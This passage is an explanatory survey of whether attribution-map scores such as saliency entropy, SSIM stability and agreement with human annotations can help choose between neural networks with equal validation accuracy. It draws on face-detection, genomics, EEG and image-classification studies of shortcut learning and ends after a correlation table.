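# Interpretability scores as indicators of model reliability in model selection

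## Explanation scores, reliability and the choice between networks

An explanation score is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's explanations or internal workings to compare it with other networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The explanations are mostly attribution maps, also known as saliency maps, which assign each part of an input, such as a pixel in an image or a base in a DNA sequence, a number for its importance to the network's output. A score might measure how concentrated the maps are, how little they change when the input changes slightly, or how well they match the region a human expert marked as relevant.

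Some researchers propose using explanation scores to choose between networks. A team that trains many networks for one task often finds that several do equally well on the usual tests, and it has to choose one. A good explanation score may be evidence that a network's predictions will be reliable in use. But the score may simply rise and fall with accuracy, which the team has already measured, or it may reflect something else, such as how easy the network is to explain.

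### How a team picks a network

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) summarises the standard workflow. A team splits its labelled examples at random into training data and validation data. It picks an architecture (the network's design) and trains the network by adjusting its weights to minimise the average error on the training data. The team repeats this with other architectures and settings, then keeps the network that performs best on the validation data. When many networks are compared, the best one's lead is probably due in part to luck, so careful teams measure it once more on test data that played no part in the training or the choice.

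Validation accuracy on a random split is a good estimate of how often a network will be right on data that resemble the data in hand. But the random split also means that the validation data share every quirk of the training data. Teney and colleagues give the example of photographs in which birds mostly appear in nature and cars mostly appear in cities. A network can label nearly all of them correctly from the background alone, so its validation accuracy will be high even though it is likely to mislabel a bird in a street. The background is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

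Validation scores also leave more networks effectively tied than a ranked table suggests. Scores vary between training runs partly because each run uses a different random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected published figures on how much medical-imaging scores change when only the seed changes, and took about one percentage point as typical. When they simulated comparisons between two methods with that much variation, a lead of about one point was very likely to give a false claim of superiority, whatever the size of the test set, and a safe claim needed a lead of more than three points. A bigger test set doesn't help much because it only measures the score of the one trained network more precisely,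 not how much the score would change if the team trained it again. Their estimates of seed variation come from datasets of a few hundred cases, and they expect less variation on larger ones.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A tie matters because the tied networks are often not interchangeable, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These networks may behave differently under distribution shift, which is any difference between a network's training data and the data it receives in use.

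In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. They scored 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet test images, give or take 0.11 of a point, so they were nearly identical by the usual standard. The researchers then ran a stress test, which uses inputs that probe a particular weakness, in this case pixelated versions of the photographs. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Networks one standard deviation below and above that average would get about 17% and 22% of the pixelated images right.

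All 50 networks handle pixelation badly, so no choice among them would have prevented the fall in average accuracy. But the spread in accuracy is about twenty times wider than it was on the ordinary images, so the choice of network would have mattered if the team had had anything to base it on. Differences of a tenth of a point in ordinary accuracy are hardly a basis for ranking.

The most direct remedy is to test the candidate networks on data from the conditions in which they will work. Stress tests can also compare accuracy across subgroups, or alter an input in one specific way and check whether the output responds as it should. These tests require the team to know what shift to expect and to have examples of it, and a hospital that buys a new scanner next year has neither the knowledge nor the examples. Researchers have therefore looked for a second criterion that needs only the networks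 and the data in hand. D'Amour and colleagues name explanations as one possibility. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, cites earlier work that compared the attributions of networks from the same pipeline to detect underspecification.

Any such criterion relies on an assumption from outside the data. Teney and colleagues argue that, without one, accuracy on familiar data cannot select for accuracy on shifted data. They say the assumption could come from validation data from the shifted conditions, domain expertise, or rules of thumb for the task. An explanation score is one such rule of thumb. Someone who prefers concentrated maps assumes that the evidence for the right answer sits in a small part of the image. That is plausible for a face in a photograph, but less so for a medical scan in which the relevant sign is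 a texture spread over the whole organ.

### Attribution maps

Gradient saliency is the most basic method of producing a map. It measures each pixel's importance by the size of the gradient, which is how much the network's output would change if the pixel changed by a tiny amount. The maps tend to be speckled, and researchers often smooth them before use.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works further inside the network, at the last layer that scans the image for visual patterns. It uses the gradients of the predicted class to map which positions in that layer count towards the prediction. The map is coarse. In the networks that *Explain To Me* (Crum, Tinsley and colleagues, 2023) examined, it is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, which software stretches to cover an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

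Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, often an all-black image. It moves in small steps along a straight line from the baseline to the real image, adds up each pixel's gradients along the way, and multiplies each total by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, a paper on gene splicing, points out that the baseline works like a human "what if", because people attribute a difference between two things to whatever is present in one and absent from the other.

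SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. It measures how much the output changes when a given feature joins a set of other features, and averages that change over the possible sets. Any real input has too many sets to evaluate them all, so SHAP approximates the average. *Big data and deep learning for RNA biology* accordingly groups it with the methods that perturb an input and observe the output.

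Saliency methods can give different maps for the same network and input, and Grad-CAM maps also depend on the choice of layer. An explanation score therefore depends on the network, the mapping method and the images used. Scores for two networks are comparable only if the method and images are the same for both.

Crum and colleagues reduce maps to numbers because nobody can look at a map for every image in a large dataset. They had in mind the choice between networks that perform alike on a benchmark. Maps can distinguish networks that have similar accuracy. Teney and colleagues trained networks under a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features, and obtained three that gave the same answers to most questions about a set of pictures. All three answered yes when asked whether a man in one photograph was wearing glasses, but Grad-CAM showed them relying on different parts of the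 scene. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) reports a similar result for METABRIC, a breast-cancer dataset. A search for deliberately different solutions found three high-performing networks whose important genes had no overlap with those of ten ordinary training runs.

Attribution maps contain information that validation accuracy lacks, but it may be the wrong information for choosing between networks. If a disease affects many genes, two networks can rely on different genes and be equally reliable, so the difference between their maps does not show which one to keep.

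### Three things "reliable" can mean

Calling a network reliable may mean that it is accurate on new data of the same kind as its training data, which validation and test accuracy measure directly. It may also mean that the network stays accurate under distribution shift, which is harder to measure and is usually what matters in a hospital or on a road. Both are forms of predictive reliability, which concerns whether the network's answers are right.

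Explanation reliability is how far an explanation can be trusted to describe what the network is doing. It differs from model reliability, because a network that predicts poorly can still have fully reliable explanations. To measure it, researchers need cases where they know what the explanation should show. Reynolds and Pan (2025) created such cases in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* by adding artificial genetic variants with known effects to data on human height. They then checked whether attribution methods identified those variants.

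*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment showing that these properties do not always occur together. The researchers drew images containing one or two crosses and trained a network to tell which. Every training image also contained a small box, in the bottom right corner if there were two crosses and in the bottom left if there was one. The box was a shortcut that always gave the right answer in training and was easier to learn than counting. In the validation and test images, the researchers swapped the corners, so a network relying on the box would get every answer wrong.

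An ordinary network learned the shortcut and scored an AUC of 0 on the swapped images. (AUC measures how well a classifier ranks one class above the other; 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a fully reversed ranking.) The same network would have looked excellent on images with the box in its old corner. Its attribution maps, made with integrated gradients, highlighted the box. This explanation was sound because the network did rely on the box, even though its predictions failed under the shift.

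The researchers trained a second network on images in which they had scrambled everything outside the area around the crosses. This network could not learn about the box, and it generalised to the swapped images, yet its maps also highlighted the box. It may have reacted slightly to an object it had never seen in training, but the box cannot have determined its answers. Anyone who rejected networks whose maps highlighted the box would have rejected both, including the one that generalised. This is one pair of networks on a toy problem, and for the other training methods in the same experiment, cleaner maps did go with better generalisation. Still, the pair shows that one kind of reliability doesn't guarantee another.

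### When a score would be diagnostic

Suppose a doctor can often see at a glance which patients are ill, and her clinic buys a thermometer. Its readings agree well with her impressions, high for patients who look ill and normal for those who look fine, so she has learned nothing new from it yet. The thermometer becomes useful if, of two patients who look equally well, the one with the higher reading more often turns out to have an infection.

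An explanation score could reveal that a network with good validation accuracy will fail under distribution shift, much as a thermometer can reveal an infection in a patient who looks well. A score is diagnostic if, among networks with the same validation accuracy, those with better scores tend to predict better on new data, including data unlike the training data. Statistical tests can measure a score's added information, which is what it contributes beyond accuracy. A plain correlation between score and validation accuracy is little help in judging whether a score is diagnostic. A score that closely follows accuracy across a mix of good and bad networks could be redundant because it does so, while a score unrelated to validation accuracy could still identify the network that stays accurate on pixelated photographs.

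Viviano and colleagues suggest that the root cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. If a network relies on the overall contrast of pictures from one hospital, for example, a map of the regions that influence its prediction may look normal. An explanation score could therefore be useful for detecting shortcuts confined to one part of the image but useless for detecting other shortcuts.

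An interpretability score can also become a worse indicator of reliability once people optimize for it. If a team trains networks to score well, or searches hundreds of them for the top scorer, some may score highly for reasons unrelated to reliability. A score meant for choosing networks therefore has to remain a good indicator of reliability even when networks are trained or selected for high scores.

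*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the related argument that any interpretation of a network should yield claims about where the network will fail, which others can check. Researchers take four positions on whether explanation scores can meet this standard.

On the diagnostic view, represented by Crum and colleagues, a good explanation score is evidence that a network's predictions will hold up on new data. On the separate-property view, such scores show which network can be usefully explained, which need not be the one that predicts best. This view draws on *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022). Sceptics, including Viviano and colleagues, hold that good-looking explanations are often misleading about how well a network generalises. On the targeted-prediction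 view, researchers can use a network's internals to forecast its behaviour on unseen data when they test a specific hypothesis about the rule it has learned. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for this view.

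## Entropy and stability of saliency maps as signs of a better network

The simplest explanation scores need only the candidate networks and a set of images. Software computes them from attribution maps, so nobody has to mark the important region. Crum and colleagues proposed five such scores and tested them on synthetic face detection, the task of telling photographs of real people from computer-generated faces. New image generators keep appearing, so a detector in use will meet fakes unlike those in its training data, and its makers want to know beforehand whether it is likely to miss them.

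On the diagnostic view, a well-trained detector's saliency maps should concentrate on the face, because the evidence should be there. Neither harmless changes to the image nor a different random seed should move the highlighted area to another part of the face. A network with high accuracy but scattered maps may have learned a shortcut, which the maps might reveal even though validation accuracy would not.

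Developers can already compute measures like these with ordinary tools. NRTK's *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, a worked example for a software toolkit, calculates the entropy of saliency maps and the correlation between the maps for original and altered images.

### Measuring how concentrated a map is

Salience entropy measures how spread out an attribution map is. The calculation first divides each cell's value by the total of all the cells, which gives every cell a share p of the map's importance. For a map with n cells, the normalised entropy is

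H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n

The part before the division is Shannon entropy in bits. Its maximum is log₂ n, reached when all n cells have equal shares. Dividing by that maximum puts every map on a scale from 0 (all the importance in one cell) to 1 (importance spread evenly).

In a four-cell saliency map, one cell might cover a face and the other three the background. If the face cell has a 0.7 share of the total saliency and the others have 0.1 each, the face cell contributes 0.36 bits of entropy and each background cell contributes 0.33, for a total of 1.36 bits. The maximum for four cells is 2 bits, so the normalised entropy is 0.68.

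Now suppose the 0.7 moves to a background cell and the face gets 0.1. The entropy is still 0.68, because the formula does not depend on where the four numbers are. Entropy therefore measures whether a map is concentrated, but not whether it is concentrated on the right thing. In the experiment by Viviano and colleagues, a map that highlighted only the misleading box in the corner would have had very low entropy.

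The entropy of an image can also mean the entropy of its intensity histogram, which counts how many cells have each value and ignores where they are. In the four-cell map, one cell has the value 0.7 and three have the value 0.1, so the shares are one quarter and three quarters, and the histogram entropy is 0.81 bits. The two kinds of entropy can give opposite results. A map with 0.25 in every cell has the highest possible spatial entropy because its importance is spread evenly, but its histogram entropy is zero because all its cells have the same value. A team that selects for low histogram entropy could therefore choose the network with the flattest maps.

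Crum and colleagues explain that they treat the map as a distribution over positions and do not sort its values into bins, although their formula describes p as the probability of an intensity, as in the histogram version. Their divisor confirms this, since log₂ 49, or about 5.61 bits, is the maximum entropy for the 49 positions of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map. They calculate entropy on that grid rather than on the enlarged version that people look at, because enlarging a map adds no information.

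A normalised entropy is easier to picture as a number of cells. A 49-cell map with entropy H is as spread out as one that divides its importance evenly among 49^H cells. An entropy of 0.9 corresponds to about 33 cells, and 0.8 to about 22.

### Scores that compare one map with another

The other four scores depend on how similar two maps are. Crum and colleagues measure this with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers originally developed to estimate how noticeable the differences between two images would be to a human viewer:

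SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values of the two maps, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances. The covariance, σ₁₂, is positive if the maps tend to be high in the same cells and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by a number close to zero. Two identical maps have an SSIM of 1.

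Unlike entropy, SSIM changes when the peak of the four-cell map moves. The map with 0.7 on the face and the map with 0.7 on one background cell have the same average and variance, but their covariance is negative. Without the small constants, their SSIM is −0.33.

Two of the scores measure input stability. For the noise score, the researchers add random noise to an image and compare the new map with the map for the clean image. They reason that a robust network should keep relying on the same features as the image gets worse. However, a network that produced the same map for every image would also get a perfect score, so the score is meaningful only for networks whose maps depend on the image.

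The geometric score uses shifts, flips and 90-degree rotations. The researchers transform the image, compute a new saliency map, undo the transformation on that map, and compare the result with the original map. If a network relies on the shape of an eye, the highlight should move with the eye. If it relies on whatever is in the upper left of the frame, the highlight will stay there, and undoing the transformation will move it away from its position in the original map.

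The blurring score tests whether the highlighted regions matter to the network. The researchers make two copies of each image, blurring the highlighted regions in one and everything else in the other. They chose blurring because blacking out a region would add sharp edges. Blurring the highlighted regions should disrupt both the map and the predictions, so a low SSIM counts as good for the first copy, while a high SSIM counts as good for the second because blurring the rest should change little.

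To measure retraining stability, the researchers train several networks with the same architecture, data and loss function (the quantity that training minimises) but different random seeds. The score is the average SSIM over all pairs of networks and all test images. Ten networks form 45 pairs. Suppose three networks produce four-cell maps, two with the peak on the face and one with it on a background cell. The three pairs have SSIMs of 1, −0.33 and −0.33, so the average is 0.11. If all three networks had their peak on the same background cell, the average would be 1.

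### The face-detection experiment

Crum and colleagues applied the scores to two common image-recognition architectures, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. They trained each in two ways, with ten networks for each of the four combinations. Ordinary training penalises a network only for giving a low probability to the correct label. The alternative was CYBORG, a method that four of the paper's authors had published earlier, which also uses regions that people marked as relevant on the training images. Its loss for one image is

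(1 − α) × MSE(human map, network's map) − α × log p(correct label)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two maps. The weight α sets the balance between matching the human map and getting the label right. Human annotations therefore play a part in training the guided networks, although none of the five scores uses them. (Measuring annotation overlap directly is a separate approach.)

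The test set contained 4,000 photographs of real people and 4,000 synthetic faces, 1,000 from each of four versions of the StyleGAN image generator. The table shows the averages for each combination. AUROC is another name for AUC.

| Measure | Ordinary DenseNet | Ordinary ResNet | Guided DenseNet | Guided ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Salience entropy (lower counts as better) | 0.894 | 0.875 | 0.813 | 0.859 |
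| Retraining stability | 0.747 | 0.392 | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| SSIM after adding noise | 0.555 | 0.265 | 0.494 | 0.485 |
| SSIM after shifts | 0.825 | 0.609 | 0.841 | 0.716 |
| SSIM after flips | 0.690 | 0.491 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| SSIM after rotations | 0.852 | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| SSIM after blurring highlighted regions (lower counts as better) | 0.501 | 0.698 | 0.591 | 0.757 |
| SSIM after blurring the rest | 0.849 | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.781 |

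The guided and ordinary DenseNets share the highest AUROC, but the guided one ranks first on entropy and the ordinary one ranks last. A team choosing by entropy would have preferred either ResNet to the ordinary DenseNet, including the ordinary ResNet, whose AUROC of 0.54 is barely better than guessing. The differences in entropy are also modest. The guided DenseNet's maps are about as spread out as an even map over 24 of the 49 cells, and the ordinary DenseNet's are about as spread out as an even map over 32.

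Retraining stability correctly ranks the ordinary ResNet last, by a wide margin. But it wrongly ranks the guided ResNet (0.929) above the ordinary DenseNet (0.747), which has the higher AUROC. The guided ResNet also scores higher than the guided DenseNet, but the difference of 0.007 is too small to matter.

The input-stability scores match the AUROCs better. The scores for noise, shifts and flips all rank the two DenseNets above the guided ResNet, and the guided ResNet above the ordinary one, as the AUROCs do. The rotation score reverses one pair, placing the guided ResNet slightly above the guided DenseNet. The researchers combine the two blurring results by subtracting the figure for the highlighted regions from 1 and averaging the difference with the figure for the rest. The combined scores, in the order of the table, are 0.67, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.51, which also agrees with the AUROCs.

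This agreement is weak evidence, because four combinations can easily fall into the right order by chance. Of the 24 ways to order them, two fit the AUROCs, since the two tied DenseNets can come in either order. A score unrelated to performance would therefore have a one in twelve chance of a perfect match, and with several scores to try, a match or two would not be surprising. The scores are also not independent. If DenseNet maps are steadier than ResNet maps for some architectural reason unrelated to detecting fakes, the noise, shift and flip scores could all give the right order.

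The detectors are also weak, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.68, whereas model selection usually means choosing among networks that all do well on familiar data. A score might separate poor networks from very poor ones and still not identify which one of ten good networks will fail on new data.

When the researchers blurred the highlighted regions, the ordinary DenseNet's AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.44 and the guided DenseNet's fell to 0.52, so those regions evidently mattered. The guided ResNet performed about as well as on the original images whether the highlighted regions or the background was blurred. Perhaps useful evidence was present in several places, or its maps did not show what it relied on. Crum and colleagues describe the ResNet's steady maps as robustness, although by their own reasoning a map should change when the important regions disappear. They also write that guided training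 generally raises the SSIM after blurring, but for the DenseNet with the background blurred, the SSIM fell from 0.849 to 0.687.

### Guided training changes the maps directly

CYBORG makes the comparison between ordinary and guided networks hard to interpret, because its loss function acts on the same kind of map that the scores measure. The human annotations are fairly concentrated, so a network that learns to imitate them will produce maps with lower entropy. Ten networks that learn to imitate the same annotations will also produce similar maps, which raises retraining stability. Both scores would improve even if guidance did not improve the predictions.

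The DenseNets may be an example. Guidance raised their retraining stability from 0.747 to 0.922 and lowered their entropy from 0.894 to 0.813, but their AUROC stayed at 0.68. In the ResNets, guidance raised retraining stability much more, from 0.392 to 0.929, and AUROC rose too, from 0.54 to 0.63. This result fits the diagnostic view, but also the simpler account that guidance makes maps tidier and, separately, sometimes improves detection.

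A related study gives entropy stronger support. Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023), in *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, trained DenseNets on 1,821 images and tested them on 700,000. The test images included fakes from six generators, five of which were absent from the training data, so the test measured performance under distribution shift. The average AUROC over ten networks was 0.561 with ordinary training and 0.636 with CYBORG. CYBORG's saliency maps were also more concentrated, with a normalised entropy of about 0.85, compared with 0.94 for ordinary training and 0.77 for the human annotations.

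Together, the two studies hint that concentrated maps can be informative. The ordinary and guided DenseNets tied in the smaller test by Crum and colleagues, but the kind of DenseNet with more concentrated maps did better in the broader test by Piland and colleagues. One would expect this pattern if entropy were diagnostic. However, the training settings may have differed between the studies, and the guided networks had received extra information from people about where to look, which could by itself explain their better performance.

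Piland and colleagues also plotted entropy against AUROC for 60 networks, ten from each of six training methods. Four of the methods added a term to the loss to control entropy, so the networks covered a much wider range than ordinary training produces. Lower entropy generally went with higher AUROC, but only down to a point. The best results lay between about 0.51 and 0.64 on the normalised scale, which corresponds to an even spread over roughly 7 to 12 of the 49 cells. The best of all 60 networks, with a normalised entropy of around 0.51, came from a method that minimised entropy, and that method's networks with lower entropy did worse.

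So even where entropy is informative, choosing the network with the lowest value would be a mistake. A team would need to know the best range for its own task. Piland and colleagues found theirs by testing on images from new generators, but a team with such images could simply measure each network's accuracy on them. The overall trend also combines results from six training methods that differ in more than the entropy of their maps, so it is unclear how well entropy would rank ten networks trained with the same method.

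### A recipe's stability and the choice of one network

A more basic limitation of retraining stability is that it describes a training recipe, not a particular network. The ten guided ResNets share a single score of 0.929, so a team cannot use it to choose among them. The same would be true of the 50 ResNet-50 copies, whose accuracy on pixelated photographs varied so much.

The team could get around this by scoring each network by its maps' average similarity to those of the other nine, then choosing the network with the highest score. Crum and colleagues did not test this method, and it assumes that the majority is right. When a shortcut is easy to learn, most training runs will probably find it, and the network with the lowest score may be the better choice.

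Retraining stability is more useful for comparing training recipes. The ordinary ResNet's score of 0.392 means that training often produced networks with noticeably different maps for the same face. This suggests underspecification, so a team might collect more varied data or test several networks on unusual images before trusting any of them. A high score is weaker evidence of reliability, because networks that agree can all be wrong in the same way. Stability studies on other kinds of data have compared such scores with accuracy in larger sets of networks.

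### When performance is equal

Crum and colleagues present their scores as a help in choosing among networks that perform similarly, and as a way to show the different strengths and weaknesses of each. They do not claim that the scores can replace accuracy. It would be unfair to reject the scores only because they rank networks with different AUROCs in the wrong order, since AUROC alone is enough to choose between a network at 0.54 and one at 0.68.

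Comparing the two DenseNets is the fairer test because they have the same AUROC. The guided DenseNet does better on entropy, retraining stability and the shift score, while the ordinary one does better on the noise, flip, rotation and combined blurring scores. A team would have to decide which scores matter most, and it couldn't base that decision on the experiment, which has no other measure of which DenseNet is more reliable.

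Knowing how a detector will be used can sometimes settle the matter. If it will work on badly compressed video, the noise score is clearly relevant, although measuring accuracy on noisy images would be more direct. If human examiners will check the maps, a team could reasonably prefer concentrated maps that stay the same from one version of the detector to the next. Such a network would be easier for people to work with, whether or not its predictions are better.

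Four combinations with one tie cannot show whether any of the scores is diagnostic. That would take many networks with nearly equal validation accuracy and a test on data from new sources.

### Scores that hardly differ between networks

A score can also fail to help because every candidate gets nearly the same value. In *Anticipation Before Action*, Chiossi, Imamaliyev and colleagues (2026) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity from the scalps of 28 people wearing mixed-reality headsets. Participants looked at an icon either to select it or just to observe it. Five neural network architectures learned to identify the intention from the EEG recorded during that look, before the interface responded.

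The researchers made attribution maps with LIME, a method that hides random parts of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. They then computed a score, H, for how each map distributed importance across the 64 electrodes, and another for how it did so over time. For all five architectures, both scores were between 0.98 and 1.

Chiossi and colleagues call H an entropy-based measure of concentration and treat values near 1 as a sign of highly concentrated maps. They give no formula, but the numbers make this reading doubtful. If H were 1 minus the normalised entropy, a value of 0.99 would mean that a single electrode had more than 99% of the importance. Yet they describe the maps of one architecture, EEGNetv4, as a cluster of nine electrodes. Importance spread evenly over nine of 64 electrodes would give an H of only about 0.47.

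The values fit much better if H is the normalised entropy itself. An H of 0.99 would then mean that the maps are almost flat, as spread out as an even map over about 61 of the 64 electrodes, with slightly higher values towards the back of the head. The results for the Deep4Net architecture count against this reading, because the researchers describe its maps as the broadest, yet its H for the electrodes is the lowest, at 0.98. But a difference of 0.01 between rounded figures is weak evidence, and the maps are most probably diffuse.

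On either reading, H is nearly the same across the architectures, but their accuracy varies. When the researchers trained and tested a separate network for each person, average accuracy ranged from 73.2% for Deep4Net to 78.4% for EEGInceptionERP. They also trained networks on some participants and tested them on others, which is a form of distribution shift. Deep4Net was then the most accurate, at 69.2%, and EEGInceptionERP fell to 63.1%. That test group included only a tenth of the participants, about three people, so the new order may not hold for others. Still, a team choosing between these two architectures for use with new people would have found almost no difference in H to guide it.

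## Agreement with human annotations as a selection criterion

Annotation overlap measures how well an attribution map matches the region a person marked as relevant. It can therefore distinguish a map that concentrates on a face from one that concentrates on the wall behind it, even when both have the same salience entropy. It also provides a better argument for the diagnostic view. If two networks recognise birds equally well on validation data, a person who knows birds can see from their maps which network relies on the bird and which on the background, and the one that relies on the bird should generalise better.

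This argument holds only if the map shows what the network relied on and the person marked the right evidence. In the early experiments, people read the explanations without computing a score.

### Choosing a classifier by reading its explanations

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME and tested whether its explanations could help people choose between two classifiers. The classifiers had to distinguish discussion-group messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages contained many shortcuts, such as the header word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class.

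One classifier learned from the original messages, and the other from a cleaned version without many of the words that would not generalise. On held-out messages, the first classifier scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. The researchers then tested both on 819 web pages they had collected on each subject. The first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so a team choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

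The researchers recruited 100 people online for each version of the experiment. Each person saw both classifiers' explanations for up to six messages, with up to six important words per message, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. People were good at picking the cleaned classifier with explanations from either LIME or a simpler method, but they did better with LIME.

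All these people judged the same pair of classifiers. The result shows that people without training in machine learning can read such explanations, but a single pair can't show how often explanations favour the better classifier. The pair was also easy to judge, since most readers can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

In a simulation covering many pairs of models, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, which made it a weak shortcut. In the test data it appeared in 10% of both classes and was useless. They trained pairs of random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) until two had validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart. A program simulating the user marked every artificial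 feature that appeared in the explanations as untrustworthy, then chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on marked features. Over 800 runs, LIME's explanations led to the forest with higher test accuracy more often than the simpler method's did.

This simulation nearly provides the evidence needed to support the diagnostic view, because explanations could often distinguish the forests when validation accuracy could not. But the simulated user knew exactly which features were artificial, so the result shows only that explanations can contain the information missing from validation accuracy for someone who already knows what a shortcut looks like. Human annotations are an attempt to supply that knowledge.

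In a third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing the classifier's explanations, 10 students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Most of the students were already suspicious, but the explanations helped them identify the problem.

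### The tag in the horse photographs

In the best-known case, the shortcut arose without anyone planting it. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the local patterns in an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. The deep network was much better overall, but the two were nearly equal on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher classifier.

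The researchers made attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the classifier's output, dividing it among the inputs to each stage until every pixel has a share. The deep network's maps highlighted the horses, while the Fisher classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The people who built the benchmark had not noticed the tags.

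In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network. The maps suggested where to look, and the edits showed that the tag determined the Fisher classifier's answer.

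Bach and colleagues argued that teams should use such maps in model selection. They also turned the comparison with human annotations into a number, using the boxes that annotators had drawn around each object:

μ = (average importance of pixels outside the box) / (average importance of pixels inside the box)

A high μ means the classifier relies heavily on an object's surroundings. The Fisher classifier had a high μ for boats because it relied on the water beneath them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it classified the picture as an aeroplane.

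The ratio is less informative for some other classes. The Fisher classifier had a low μ for sheep because it relied on wool texture, which is inside the box. But its average precision for sheep was 49.6%, compared with 74.0% for the deep network, which also used the animal's outline.

The deep network had one of its lowest ratios for aeroplanes, but it too had learned a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at the edges, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue sky. They found that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. They had missed the shortcut when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye, and discovered it only when software grouped the maps by similarity. A network can therefore have a good average overlap even though it uses a shortcut on some images.

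### Overlap as an AUC

*Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality* (Jia, Frank and colleagues, 2021) makes the fullest case for annotation overlap as a selection criterion. It treats a map's values as predictions of which pixels the expert marked and scores the map by their AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen marked pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen unmarked one, counting a tie as half. A random map would score about 0.5.

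Suppose an expert marks the face cell in the four-cell map from the discussion of entropy. If that cell has the 0.7 share, it ranks above the other three and the overlap is 1. If a background cell has the 0.7 share, the face cell ranks below it and ties with the other two, so the overlap is (0 + ½ + ½) / 3, or 0.33.

The AUC has the advantage of needing no cut-off between important and unimportant pixels. In one study, a map had an AUC of 0.64, but the share of the expert-annotated region that it recovered fell from 0.48 to 0.04 as the cut-off rose from 0 to 0.2.

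The AUC has a drawback too, because it rewards a map for covering the whole marked region. Suppose a bird fills 30 cells of a 100-cell map and a network identifies the species from three cells around the beak, with zero importance everywhere else. Those three cells outrank all the background, but the other 27 bird cells only tie with the background, so the overlap is 0.55, barely better than a random map would score. The network's salience entropy would be excellent and it relies entirely on the bird, so a low overlap does not prove that a network uses a shortcut.

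### Seven networks and two datasets

Jia and colleagues trained seven architectures on two tasks. The first was to identify bird species in a public collection of 11,788 photographs in 200 categories, with a box around each bird. The second was to detect kahikatea, a conifer native to New Zealand, in 534 images in which experts had marked the trees' pixels. The researchers made maps with four methods and calculated the correlation between accuracy and overlap across the seven networks.

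All eight correlations were positive, ranging from 0.52 to 0.75 for the birds and from 0.67 to 0.79 for the trees. The researchers conclude that accuracy and explanation quality are strongly correlated. The table also shows the correlations recalculated from the published scores with one influential network left out.

| Mapping method | Birds, all seven | Birds, without AlexNet | Trees, all seven | Trees, without DenseNet |
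|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| GradientShap | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Backpropagation | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

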